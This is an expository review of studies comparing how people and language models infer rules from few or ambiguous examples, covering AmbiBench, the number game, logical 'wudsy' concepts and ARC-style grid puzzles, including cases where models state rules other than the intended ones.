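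The best model, text-davinci-002, surprised the researchers by doing significantly better than people. Text-davinci-003 also did significantly better. Jurassic-1 Jumbo and curie did about as well as people and better than the remaining OpenAI models. Curie beat davinci, a base model 26 times its size, though feedback training improved davinci and made curie worse. Flan-T5 and T0++ did worse than people, and T0++ was near chance even in the "Q" and "A" layout, the one in which it gave valid answers. Neither people nor any of the models came close to the ideal learner.

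By the end of a series, even the smallest models were giving valid answers. They had learned that the answer was X or Y but not which sentences got which, so trouble with the answer format doesn't explain why the weaker models lagged.

The gap between people and the ideal learner is partly due to the ideal learner starting with only the template's two features to consider. A person who reads about a photographer in a restaurant and a mountain lion in a river might consider rules about danger, water, food or the length of the sentence. Each labelled sentence eliminates about half of the wrong rules, so someone who starts with sixteen rules in mind needs a few more examples than someone who starts with two. The models had the same disadvantage, but text-davinci-002 still needed fewer examples than people did.

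Tamkin and colleagues found no sign of careless participants or automated accounts. Most people spent between four and eight minutes on the series, did not seem to be guessing and left thoughtful comments. The researchers still warn against calling the result "superhuman performance", given the narrow sample and the chance that people, unlike models, grew tired or distracted over twenty sentences. The warning is reasonable, also because paid participants had no financial reason to look beyond a rule that worked most of the time. The study does not describe any bonus for correct answers.

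Better accuracy can also mean less agreement. If people label 80% of the sentences correctly, a model labels 95% correctly, and their errors are unrelated, they give the same label 77% of the time. A model that made the same mistakes as people would agree with them far more often. The twenty-example experiment measures how quickly a respondent gives up a wrong reading once the evidence goes against it. Text-davinci-002's result is encouraging for someone who wants a model to learn from corrections, but it is weak evidence about whether the model's first guess was the one a person would have made.

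The early answers in each series would be more informative about how many people begin with negation. After one example, half of the next sentences are disambiguating items, and 32 people saw sentences from each template. Scoring those early answers by feature would give another estimate, from participants who were not in the first experiment.

### Performing a task without naming it

To see whether a model could say how it had read a prompt, Tamkin and colleagues questioned it after the twenty examples. They asked text-davinci-002 "What is the [category withheld]?" and sorted its answers by hand, ten for each feature. For text-davinci-003, they sorted twenty for each feature. This model often replied that it would need more context, so they changed the question to ask for its best guess.

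Both models sometimes named the right feature, especially when it was religious leaders or proper nouns. They struggled to name the other four, even though they labelled the sentences well. Some answers named the wrong task, such as "animals" when the labels followed outdoor places, and others named no task, such as "The category is withheld". In preliminary tests, none of the other models could name the task.

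A model's description of a task is therefore poor evidence of the rule behind its labels. A user who got the answer "animals" would have concluded that the model had misread the prompt, when it was sorting by location as intended. Disambiguating items avoid this problem because they test the labels directly.

However, the result may exaggerate the models' difficulty, because the question is ambiguous. It can be a request to infer the rule from the examples or a factual question about a word that someone has removed, and "The category is withheld" is a fair reply to the second. The researchers also don't report asking participants to name the rule. People, too, may sort sentences correctly and then give an inaccurate description of how they did it.

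Research on a later model has the same gap in its human evidence. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) compares GPT-4 with people who had learned rules, such as "same color as another object", from labelled examples. The study also had GPT-4 state its rules in words and scored each by the share of known labels it accounted for. The paper cautions that these stated rules were not guaranteed to match closely how GPT-4 classified the objects. On the more complex rules, which require first-order logic (they describe how an object relates to others), GPT-4's stated rules were less accurate than people's classifications.

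GPT-4's rules also tended to be longer than those of a Bayesian model built to prefer short ones. The human data contained no interpretable reports of the rules participants had used, so it is unclear whether people's rules were short too. According to *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, people may have had rules more like GPT-4's. Two respondents can thus agree on every label in an experiment while following rules that would give different labels on other items.

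### Names and storage regions

Tamkin and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, the employee whose two example commands both create cloud storage in Japan for people with Japanese names. The examples could mean that all storage belongs in Japan or that the region should suit the person's name. They gave text-davinci-002 ten White American names, ten Indian names and ten Greek names, and recorded which region it wrote into the command.

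The model placed storage outside Japan far more often for White American names, such as Emily Davis, than for Indian names such as Priya Sharma or Greek names such as Eleni Oikonomou. It typically chose regions in the United States and Europe instead. Neither reading predicts this difference between names. If all storage belonged in Japan, the name should not have mattered, and if the region depended on the name, the model should have placed storage outside Japan about as often for Indian and Greek names as for American ones.

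Two customers could therefore make the same request and have their files stored on different continents because of their names. The researchers point out that the employee might easily miss this, since real commands can be long and have many settings. Every command would still run, so only someone who checked the region would see that the model had chosen it.

One more example was enough to fix the problem for a given group of names. When the prompt also showed a command that put storage in Japan for a person with a Greek name, for instance, the model handled other Greek names almost perfectly. Such an example contradicts one of the two rules, as a hiker labelled X does in the hawk prompt. The researchers report this effect only within each group, so it is unclear whether a Greek example would also have kept Emily Davis's storage in Japan.

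No participants saw the storage prompts, so the case shows that the model is inconsistent with itself but not whether people would agree with it. It isn't obvious how people would answer. Someone who knows that companies like to keep data close to their customers might well vary the region, although a name is weak evidence of where a person lives.

### No rerun on current models

Nobody appears to have published results on the six tasks for models from 2025 or 2026. A current model would probably do very well on the twenty-example test, because GPT-6 Astra reliably identified users' rules in *ICLWorld*. The results of the first experiment are harder to predict, because it withholds the feature and so leaves no correct answer for a better model to find. Newer models might share the human leaning towards negation, or they might consistently favour proper nouns.

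The experiment would not be difficult to rerun, since Tamkin and colleagues released their code and the benchmark data. All participants could see prompts from the noun and negation template. With a hundred participants and every answer scored by the feature it followed, the estimate of how many people follow negation would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

Newer benchmarks have moved towards agents and realistic work. *AmbiBench* (2026), which is unrelated to the 2022 benchmark of the same name, tests agents that operate a mobile phone. It contains 240 tasks across 25 apps, such as shopping and messaging, with instructions at four levels of clarity. The agent cannot finish 108 of the tasks without interacting with the user. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tests data science agents, which have to build a predictive model from a prompt that leaves open either what to predict or how to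 judge the predictions. This is task ambiguity in the same sense as in the 2022 benchmark, but with much higher stakes.

These benchmarks are better suited to measuring how much ambiguity harms a user than to comparing default readings. Both start from a complete set of requirements or an original task and use it as the designated task. *Ambig-DS* also used language models to write candidate versions of its ambiguous prompts and to check them against a fixed list of criteria. This is an efficient way to build a large test, but models may label a prompt ambiguous when people would find only one sensible reading, or miss an ambiguity that people would notice immediately.

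## Extending a concept from a few examples

AmbiBench's prompts each fit two sensible rules, but a handful of examples can fit many more. The number game tests how people and models choose among the possible rules. Participants learn that a computer program produces whole numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule. They see a few of its numbers, such as 2 and 8, and say which others it would produce. The rule could be, for example, even numbers, powers of two or numbers below 10. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, introduced the game in the late 1990s.

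Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016) collected answers from 606 people about 255 sets of one to four numbers. Some answers were based on rules, such as "powers of two", and others on closeness, such as "numbers near 50". Each set came from one of 79 concepts, but other concepts usually fit it too, so researchers compare the answers with one another instead of marking them right or wrong.

### Weighing the possible concepts

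The standard account of the game is Bayesian and has three parts. The prior is how plausible each concept seems before any numbers appear. The likelihood is the probability that a concept would produce the numbers in the set. If the program picks at random from the members of concept *h*, and *h* has |*h*| members, the likelihood of a set *X* of *n* numbers is

$$P(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

when all the numbers belong to *h*, and zero otherwise. A small concept therefore beats a large one that fits equally well, and its advantage grows with every example. Researchers call this the size principle.

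Six numbers in range are powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), and fifty are even. With equal priors, "powers of two" is (50/6)<sup>2</sup>, or about 69, times as probable as "even numbers" after the examples 2 and 8. The ratio would be only 8 to 1 after 2 alone, but 579 to 1 after 2, 8 and 32, because a program that could produce any even number would be unlikely to produce three powers of two in a row.

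In the number game, the rule determines which numbers appear, so the selection of numbers is evidence about the rule. The selection of sentences in the hawk prompt was not, because the experimenter chose them and the rule only determined their labels.

The third part is averaging. A Bayesian learner adds up the probabilities of all the concepts that include the number in question, rather than settling on one concept. Suppose the only candidates are powers of two, even numbers and the range from 2 to 8, with equal priors. The range has seven members, almost as few as the powers of two. After seeing 2 and 8, the learner gives powers of two a probability of 57%, the range 42% and even numbers 1%.

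| Number in question | Concepts that include it | Probability that it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All three | 100% |
| 16 | Powers of two, even numbers | 58% |
| 5 | The range from 2 to 8 | 42% |
| 10 | Even numbers | 1% |

A learner that kept only the most probable concept would accept 16 and reject 5 outright.

### People and o1-mini

Bazigaran and Sohn gave all 255 sets to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. For each set, they asked ten times about every number from 1 to 100. They compared the answers with Bigelow and Piantadosi's human data, and compared both with a Bayesian model that divided its prior equally between rules and ranges. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the Bayesian model was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini. People also diverged more from o1-mini than from the Bayesian model.

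People and o1-mini differed most clearly after a single number. When people saw only 15, 10 or 43, they accepted some nearby numbers and some that fit a rule, such as multiples of 5. O1-mini accepted few numbers besides the one it was given. After 10 and 3, people favoured numbers close to the examples, and acceptance fell gradually with distance. After 70 and 15, which are far apart, both people and o1-mini inferred a rule. With four examples, o1-mini's answers matched the Bayesian model about as closely as people's did.

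Bazigaran and Sohn then adjusted the prior to fit each group. The best fit gave rules a weight of 0.9 for people and 1.0 for o1-mini, so people also relied mainly on rules but gave some weight to closeness. To find out what else differed, the researchers changed one part of the Bayesian model at a time.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
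| Complete, equal weight on rules and ranges | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Complete, fitted to each group | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Most probable concept only, no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Smallest fitting concept only, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The fit to people's answers is much worse without averaging over concepts. Bazigaran and Sohn take this as a sign that people weigh several concepts at once. However, each human figure is an average over at least nine people, so the same graded answers would appear if each person chose one concept and different people chose different ones. Ten runs of one language model are less likely to differ in this way.

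O1-mini's answers best fit a maximum-likelihood learner, which always chooses the smallest concept containing the examples. After one example, that concept is a range containing only that number, so the learner rejects the other 99. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that this strategy explains o1-mini's failure to generalise, and suggest that limited memory may keep the model from considering several concepts. But the strategy mostly redescribes the failure, since anything that made the model answer no after one example would improve the fit in the same way. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the fitted weight of 1.0 on rules, because a learner that considered only rules could not choose a range with one member.

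How closely a respondent matches the Bayesian model is also a poor guide to how closely it matches people. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, tested Tenenbaum's model on 51 of the same sets and found that its predictions had a correlation of only 0.66 with people's answers. For 66 and 78, the model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 53% and "even numbers" 5%, roughly the ratio the size principle predicts, but people leaned towards even numbers. For 8, 80 and 48, the model strongly favours multiples of 8, but people also accepted other even numbers, numbers ending in 8 and all the numbers in the 80s.

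Lake and colleagues then trained a small neural network to imitate the Bayesian model and adjusted it to fit human answers, which raised the correlation to 0.81. The adjusted network relied more on odd and even numbers and on last digits, and less on powers and other multiples. So a language model that read 66 and 78 as multiples of 6 would look Bayesian but disagree with most people.

### Wording, yes-or-no answers and the age of the model

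The gap between people and o1-mini may come partly from Bazigaran and Sohn's use of a single short prompt, since wording can change the result considerably. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, on the same human data. When asked a plain question, the models showed no clear sign of the size principle. After seeing 93, 43, 83 and 53, people strongly favoured numbers ending in 3 over odd numbers in general, but GPT-4o did not.

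When the researchers added a list of each number's properties to the prompt, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two, GPT-4o's preference for the smallest concept came close to that of people, who had received no list. A lack of knowledge about the numbers did not explain the models' earlier failure, so the list seems to have helped by making the candidate concepts explicit. GPT-4o can therefore answer much as people do when a prompt sets out the options, but without the list its answers differed from theirs.

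Requiring yes-or-no answers may exaggerate the gap further. In Tenenbaum's original data, people who had seen only the number 16 rated 64 as about 50% likely to belong to the concept. A model that puts the probability at 40% may answer no in all ten runs, for a recorded score of 0%, while a group of people with varied opinions could produce 40% yes answers. This problem would be worst after one example, when few numbers are very likely or very unlikely to belong, and that is also where o1-mini did worst.

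The format can't explain all of the difference between people and models. Padmanabhan and colleagues reduced the human data to majority votes, so they treated people and models alike, and the models still differed from people under the plain prompt. But they measured the preference for small concepts and didn't separately test whether a model extends a single example. Asking o1-mini for ratings from 1 to 7 would have tested that better.

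A model's size and age probably matter too, since Wu and colleagues found that larger and newer models generally match people better across their psychology experiments. But the best model's fit on text was far below the *R*² of 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. DeepSeek-V3, a large model, also largely failed to generalize beyond the examples when Bazigaran and Sohn tested it.

Newer models may still favour rules more than people do. Three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) disagreed with most people about whether 41 belongs with 15, 39 and 35, a question from the number game. The models presumably said yes because all four numbers are odd. The narrowest range that contains the examples, 15 to 39, has 25 members, and 41 lies just outside it. The size principle favours this range over the set of odd numbers, which has 50 members, by 2<sup>3</sup>,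 or 8 to 1. This is only one item with three examples, so it doesn't show whether current models still fail after one example.

### Proposing concepts and weighing them

An earlier comparison suggests that language models can generate the concepts people consider, even when the models' direct answers differ from people's. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) used Tenenbaum's original data, in which eight people rated numbers on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4 answered yes or no ten times per number. Its prompt included four sample concepts, and one of them, "between 30 and 45", was a hint that ranges were possible.

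Ellis rescaled the model's answers to account for the different response formats, but still found them "decidedly different from humans". Rescaling can't restore information lost in the yes-or-no format, so this comparison has some of the same weakness as the one with o1-mini. Ellis also notes that GPT-4 was not wrong, since nothing establishes whether 30 belongs with 60.

Ellis then divided the work between Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, and a Bayesian calculation. Codex read the examples, proposed concepts in plain English, and turned each proposal into a short program that listed the concept's members. The Bayesian calculation weighed the proposals by the size principle and by a prior fitted to human ratings. With 50 to 100 proposals per set, the predictions came very close to people's ratings, including ratings not used in the fitting. When Codex proposed concepts without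 seeing the examples, the predictions matched the ratings poorly.

A language model's suggestions therefore included the concepts that people find natural. This makes it less likely that models differ from people because they lack the right concepts, and more likely that they weigh them differently. The evidence is indirect, because Codex proposed the concepts and GPT-4 gave the direct answers.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) extends the approach to 250 rules about lists of numbers, which people learned from a series of examples. With only five proposals, the approach fit people's accuracy far better than an older system that considered 500,000. The fit was worse when the approach processed all the examples at once instead of one after another, so the order in which people see examples appears to affect what they conclude.

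### Learning logical rules from corrections

Language models seem to behave more like people in a task with many more examples. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman reused an experiment in which people learn what an invented word such as "wudsy" means. Participants see a set of one to five objects that vary in size, colour and shape, and pick out the wudsy ones. They then see the correct answer before the next set. About 22 people completed each list of 25 sets, which contained about 75 objects in total.

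The experiment covers 112 rules. The 34 propositional rules combine features with words such as "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 are first-order rules, such as "the only medium-sized object in its set". Loo and colleagues described the objects in words to ten models, including base and chat versions of Llama 2, and gave them the correct labels for all earlier sets. The table shows results for people and the three strongest models.

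| Respondent | All rules, whole list | Propositional rules, last quarter | First-order rules, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.4% | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.4% | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 76.9% | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 79.5% | 96.9% | 78.4% |

These averages are close, and the models' results on individual rules were not unusual either. GPT-4 fell into the bottom quarter of human scores on 17% of the rules, compared with about 18% for a participant picked at random for each rule.

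Ellis had found that GPT-4 was much less accurate than humans with the same objects and rules. Loo and colleagues point to differences in the prompts as one possible reason the results differ. Ellis grouped the objects into positive and negative examples and gave sample rules, while Loo and colleagues listed each object next to its label and gave no sample rules. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two studies. When Loo and colleagues queried the same version of GPT-4 again eleven months later, with slightly different instructions, its accuracy in the last quarter fell from 81% to 78%.

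### Matching people's mistakes

Two respondents can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, so Loo and colleagues compared the share of people who called each object wudsy with the probability a model gave to that answer. The *R*² was 0.484 for GPT-4, about the same as for Gemma 7B as its developer released it.

They then trained Gemma further on people's answers to one list for each rule and tested it on another. Its *R*² rose to 0.848, higher than that of the best Bayesian model of the task, which researchers had also fitted to human answers. It was also slightly higher than the 0.81 that Ellis reached by weighing GPT-4's proposed rules, though Ellis used only the first 15 of the 25 sets.

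After training on the correct labels instead, Gemma reached 92.7% accuracy in the last quarter, but its *R*² with people was only 0.576. It had become better at the task than people, so it no longer made many of their mistakes. Training a model to give correct answers can therefore conflict with training it to agree with people.

A further experiment tested whether Gemma had merely memorised how people respond to particular rules. The researchers left 20 of the 112 rules out of the training, and the fit on those rules was about as good as when they were included. But the left-out rules shared components with the others. For example, "circle xor (not blue)", where "xor" means one or the other but not both, closely resembles some of the rules that remained.

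However, the tuned model behaved almost exactly like the original on two rules with a new ingredient, one picking out shapes of the majority colour and the other shapes of the minority colour. Even after additional training on the minority rule, its *R*² on the majority rule was only 0.22, whereas people in Ellis's experiment had learned the majority rule after about two sets. The training evidently made Gemma weigh familiar ingredients in a more human way, but didn't give it new ones.

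The finding that language models fit people at least as well as a Bayesian model therefore applies to models trained on human answers to the same kind of task. An ordinary language model's fit is closer to the untuned result. Other kinds of models can also fit people well after such training. On the last eight sets of each list, the small network that Lake and colleagues built for this task correlated with people at 0.88, compared with 0.87 before it had learned from any human answers.

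### Right labels from the wrong rule

Loo and colleagues also had GPT-4 state its rule before it labelled each new set. On propositional rules, 96.3% of its labels followed the rule it had just stated, so GPT-4 was much more consistent than the models in the AmbiBench study. Yet by the end of the list, its stated rule was equivalent to the true one for only 15 of the 34 rules (44.1%), compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian model. On first-order rules, GPT-4 never stated an equivalent rule, while the Bayesian model did so for 22.7%.

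The study counted a stated rule as equivalent to the true rule if it correctly labeled every object seen so far. Some of the 15 could therefore differ from the true rule on objects not yet seen.

A wrong rule can give mostly correct labels when few objects distinguish it from the true rule. One true rule was "circle implies blue", which excludes only circles of other colours. GPT-4 stated "rectangle or triangle", which excludes all circles. The two rules disagree only about blue circles, so GPT-4's rule correctly labelled 93% of the objects. The Bayesian model's best guess, "not circle", was the same mistake. A list with more blue circles would have exposed the error sooner.

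GPT-4 also wrote the rule before the labels in the same reply, so the 96.3% may be high because it was following a rule it had just written. Asking for a rule also changed the labels. In the last quarter, GPT-4's accuracy on propositional rules was 93.4% when it had to state a rule and 98.7% when it didn't. The stated rules are therefore good evidence of how GPT-4 labelled objects when it had to state a rule, but weaker evidence of how it labelled them otherwise.

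### First guesses and later corrections

The two studies measure different stages of learning, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether language models generalise as people do. Bazigaran and Sohn stop after four examples, when many concepts are still possible and the answers depend heavily on what each respondent considered likely beforehand. Loo and colleagues follow learning over about 75 objects, and their scores for the last quarter come after more than fifty corrections. Their examples also include objects that don't belong to the concept, which can rule out one that is too broad, whereas the number game shows only numbers that belong.

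The studies also use different standards. When GPT-4 and people are scored against correct labels, high accuracy from both guarantees agreement, as with AmbiBench's informative instructions. Given their scores under propositional rules, they must have given the same label to at least 91.9% of the late objects, even if their first guesses were completely different. Bazigaran and Sohn compare answers to questions that have no correct answer, so agreement there can't come from people and models both being accurate.

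The results are much closer when the comparison is limited to untuned models and people's own answers. An *R*² of 0.484 leaves about half of the variation in people's answers unexplained, even though many of the objects come late, when the evidence is strong. O1-mini came closer to the Bayesian model as the number of examples grew. Both results are compatible with models and people starting from different expectations and converging as evidence accumulates. The wudsy data could test this directly because they record people's answers from the first set. Scoring only the first few sets would show how well an untuned model matches people before the corrections have provided most of the evidence.

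## Intended and unintended rules in grid puzzles

In the number game and the "wudsy" task, researchers had to infer people's rules from their answers. Grid puzzles allow a more direct comparison, because researchers have collected written rules from both people and models for the same puzzles.

The puzzles follow the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, cells come in ten colours, and an answer is correct only if every cell is right.

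### Why one rule counts as intended

A few pairs of grids always fit more than one rule. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle with three-by-three grids in which each row has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's colour. Two researchers had separately written programs to produce more examples of this puzzle. One program kept to three-by-three grids. The other allowed wider grids, divided each row into three regions, and coloured the row according to which region contained the grey cell. Both programs fit the original examples, which don't show how to colour a row wider than three cells.

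Chollet chose among such rules using "core knowledge", the concepts that people may have from birth or learn very early. ARC uses concepts of objects, small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry and containment. If a simple combination of these concepts fits the examples, the designers prefer it to a complicated one. The intended rule is therefore the designers' prediction of how people will read the examples by default.

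Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) made a simpler set of puzzles on the same principle in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, using their "own intuitions about human core concepts". ConceptARC has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480. The designated rule in each puzzle is a guess about what people will see, whereas AmbiBench's task is chosen at random, so a correct answer on ConceptARC is at least some evidence of agreement with people.

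### Removing the top and bottom objects

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 items to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models had to supply the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers compared their responses with unpublished answers and rules from the people in the original ConceptARC study.

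They sorted the rules into three classes. A correct-intended rule captures the designers' idea, a correct-unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule fails on at least one example. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects from the grid:

| Respondent | Stated rule, shortened | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A participant | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
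| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by number of cells, then by colour code, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

The models received each grid as rows of digits that stood for colors, such as 0 for black and 1 for blue. Gemini used the digits to break ties between shapes of equal size. Its rule happened to remove the same two objects as the intended rule in the examples, but it gave a different result on the test grid, which counted as wrong. Beger and colleagues regard such rules as unintended rather than mistaken.

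In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers and return the second smallest. This rule also fit the examples, and this time it gave the right answer on the test item, so the score alone would have suggested that Claude had looked for the middle.

### How often people and models found the intended rule

With medium reasoning effort and grids written as digits, o3 got 77.1% of the items right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. Claude's score rises to 72.5% if correct answers in the wrong format are counted. People got 73.0% right on their first attempt.

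The rules show a difference that is not visible in these scores. The table covers only correct answers. The models' rules come from a second run in which the models could also write and run Python code. In that run, o3 scored 75.6%.

| Respondent | Correct-intended | Correct-unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| People, classified rules only | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% | – |
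| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

Beger and colleagues report that about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Excluding unclassified rules from the total raises the figure for people to about 9%, still only a third of o3's. Nearly all of the gap comes from unintended rules, since people and o3 stated incorrect ones about equally often.

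So the designers guessed well about people, at least for the puzzles people solved. When people gave an unintended rule, they still tended to describe it in terms of objects and shapes. The models' unintended rules mentioned objects less often than their intended ones.

O3 got 117 items wrong, and for 52% of them it stated an unintended rule that fit all the examples. Judging by its stated rules, about half of its errors were therefore different readings of the puzzle. Counting its correct answers too, o3 stated about 137 unintended rules. About 76 of these, or 55%, still led to the right grid, so a single test item did not expose them.

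### Colours for people, digits for models

People saw the grids as coloured pictures, while o3 received them as digits, so the two did not have the same prompt. The digits, such as 1 for blue and 4 for yellow, have a natural order that the colours lack. In another puzzle, o3 extended the "largest non-zero colour" upwards, which worked because the designers happened to give the right colour a higher number in both examples. A person who received the grids as digits might also have noticed that rule.

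Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They argue that it is fair to use digits to examine earlier claims about humanlike reasoning in models, because those claims were based on the same digits. That is a good answer to the earlier claims, but it doesn't show how closely people and models would agree given the same prompt.

The researchers also showed the models pictures. Accuracy collapsed, to 5.6% for o3 without Python and 29.2% with it, mainly because the models misread the grids. But a model can misread a few cells and still state a sensible rule. The published percentages make it possible to work out how many of the rules that fit the examples were the intended ones:

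| Model, with Python | Grids as digits | Grids as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 83% |

Pictures seem to have moved Gemini towards the intended rules but made almost no difference to o3. One possible reason is that o3 often used Python to process the images, which may have turned the colours back into numbers. The comparison is rough, because the models found far fewer fitting rules from pictures, and those they did find may have been mostly for the easier puzzles. The digits can't fully explain the unintended rules, since many of those rules concern something else, such as whether a cell touches its neighbours.

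A later test kept the grids as text but replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", which have no obvious order. GPT-5.2's accuracy on ARC's public evaluation puzzles fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. Beger and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted too closely to the digits during training on ARC puzzles. They didn't classify the model's rules, so it is unclear whether the symbols led GPT-5.2 to different rules or just made the grids harder to process.

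### Rules that are missing or unreliable

Moskvichev and colleagues asked participants to describe their solution only after a correct answer, so the data don't include participants' descriptions of the rules behind wrong answers. Many of the 27% of first attempts that failed may have followed unintended rules.

If every failed attempt and every unclassified description reflected an unintended rule, people would have found the intended rule on only 54% of attempts, slightly below o3's 57% across all its answers. This worst case for people is extreme, because some failures must have been slips in filling in the grid. People got about 91% of items right when they had three attempts, so they could correct many of their first failures, whether these were slips or misreadings.

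The *PotARCin* study hints that some of people's errors are alternative readings of the rule. It asked five newer models whether pairs of grids followed a puzzle's rule. Some pairs contained wrong answers that people had given to the original ARC puzzles, and the models accepted 8% to 31% of these as valid. Most of the models rejected people's errors less reliably than wrong grids made by a program. Beger and colleagues suggest that people's errors often come from a related but mistaken interpretation of the rule, although some are subtle slips.

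Another problem is that a model may not have used the rule it states. For grids in digits, the researchers judged that the stated rule matched the finished grid in 98% of o3's answers, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. This makes the rules believable but doesn't prove that the models used them. For example, Claude's grid matched its stated rule about the second smallest number, but it also matched the rule about the middle colour. The same problem applies to GPT-4's stated rules for logical concepts.

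Stated rules also vary from run to run. On 48 items that each model attempted three times, o3 was either right every time or wrong every time on 81%, but its stated rules fell into the same class all three times on only 54%. Some of this variation comes from how annotators classified the rules, since two annotators working independently agreed on a rule's class about 85% of the time. Still, a single stated rule is weak evidence of a model's default reading of that puzzle. The overall share of rules in each class is more reliable, and it stayed stable across the three runs.

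*PotARCin* also checked whether models' answers in other tasks agreed with the rules they had written as programs. Models wrote a program for each puzzle's rule and then, in separate conversations, did other tasks with the same puzzle, such as inventing a new pair of grids. The check covered programs that reproduced all of the puzzle's original grids. Of the answers marked wrong in the other tasks, 21% agreed with the model's own program. Those programs must have differed from the designated rule on new grids, so the model may have been following another rule consistently. The other 79% contradicted the model's own program, so a different reading of the puzzle is a less likely explanation for them.

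### Ten test items for each puzzle

More test items can expose an unintended rule, but three may not be enough. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, a rule that would have worked on all three of the puzzle's test grids.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a program to build ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles. The program combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, the rule might be to recolour everything inside a rectangle, and changing "inside" to "above" makes a new puzzle. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test items. If an unintended rule had a 55% chance of giving the right grid on each item, it would get three items right 17% of the time but ten items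 right only 0.3% of the time. The true rates are probably higher, because items from the same puzzle resemble one another.

Qwen3.5-27B, the best model tested, got 63.5% of the items right. It solved at least one item in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. The study tested only models with public weights, so the strongest commercial models might do better.

Unintended rules would produce this gap, because they work on some grids and fail on others. But ordinary slips would produce a gap too. A model that always found the intended rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten would complete all ten items only 35% of the time. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to look beyond accuracy and check whether a model's wrong grids for a puzzle all follow the same alternative rule.

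Ambiguous puzzles are a less likely explanation. The researchers reviewed every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples. Three examples cannot exclude every other rule, so passing this review means the reviewers saw no other reasonable rule. In 69% of the puzzles, at least one model solved each of the ten items, so most items were solvable.

Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles' examples. It fully solved 2% of the puzzles when each had three examples and 58% when each had 24. The extra examples excluded more unintended rules, but they also gave the network eight times as much training data.

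### Scores on the newer ARC tests

Models have since become much better at ARC puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private test set of ARC-AGI-2, a harder collection in the same format. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

One system in the 2026 competition scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how several of the system's agents write and test programs for a puzzle's rule, and another inspects and revises their answers. Testing a program on the examples can eliminate incorrect rules but not unintended ones that also fit the examples.

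Models can also score well on puzzles with only a patchy grasp of the rules. In *PotARCin*, the five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the original ARC training puzzles. But they passed all five further tests of the same rule, such as repairing a faulty pair of grids or working backwards from an output, on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Part of this drop is expected, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. However, on one puzzle, GPT-5.4 produced the right grid and then failed all five of the other tests.

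ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed examples with small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserves its reasoning between steps. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% on an adapted setup.

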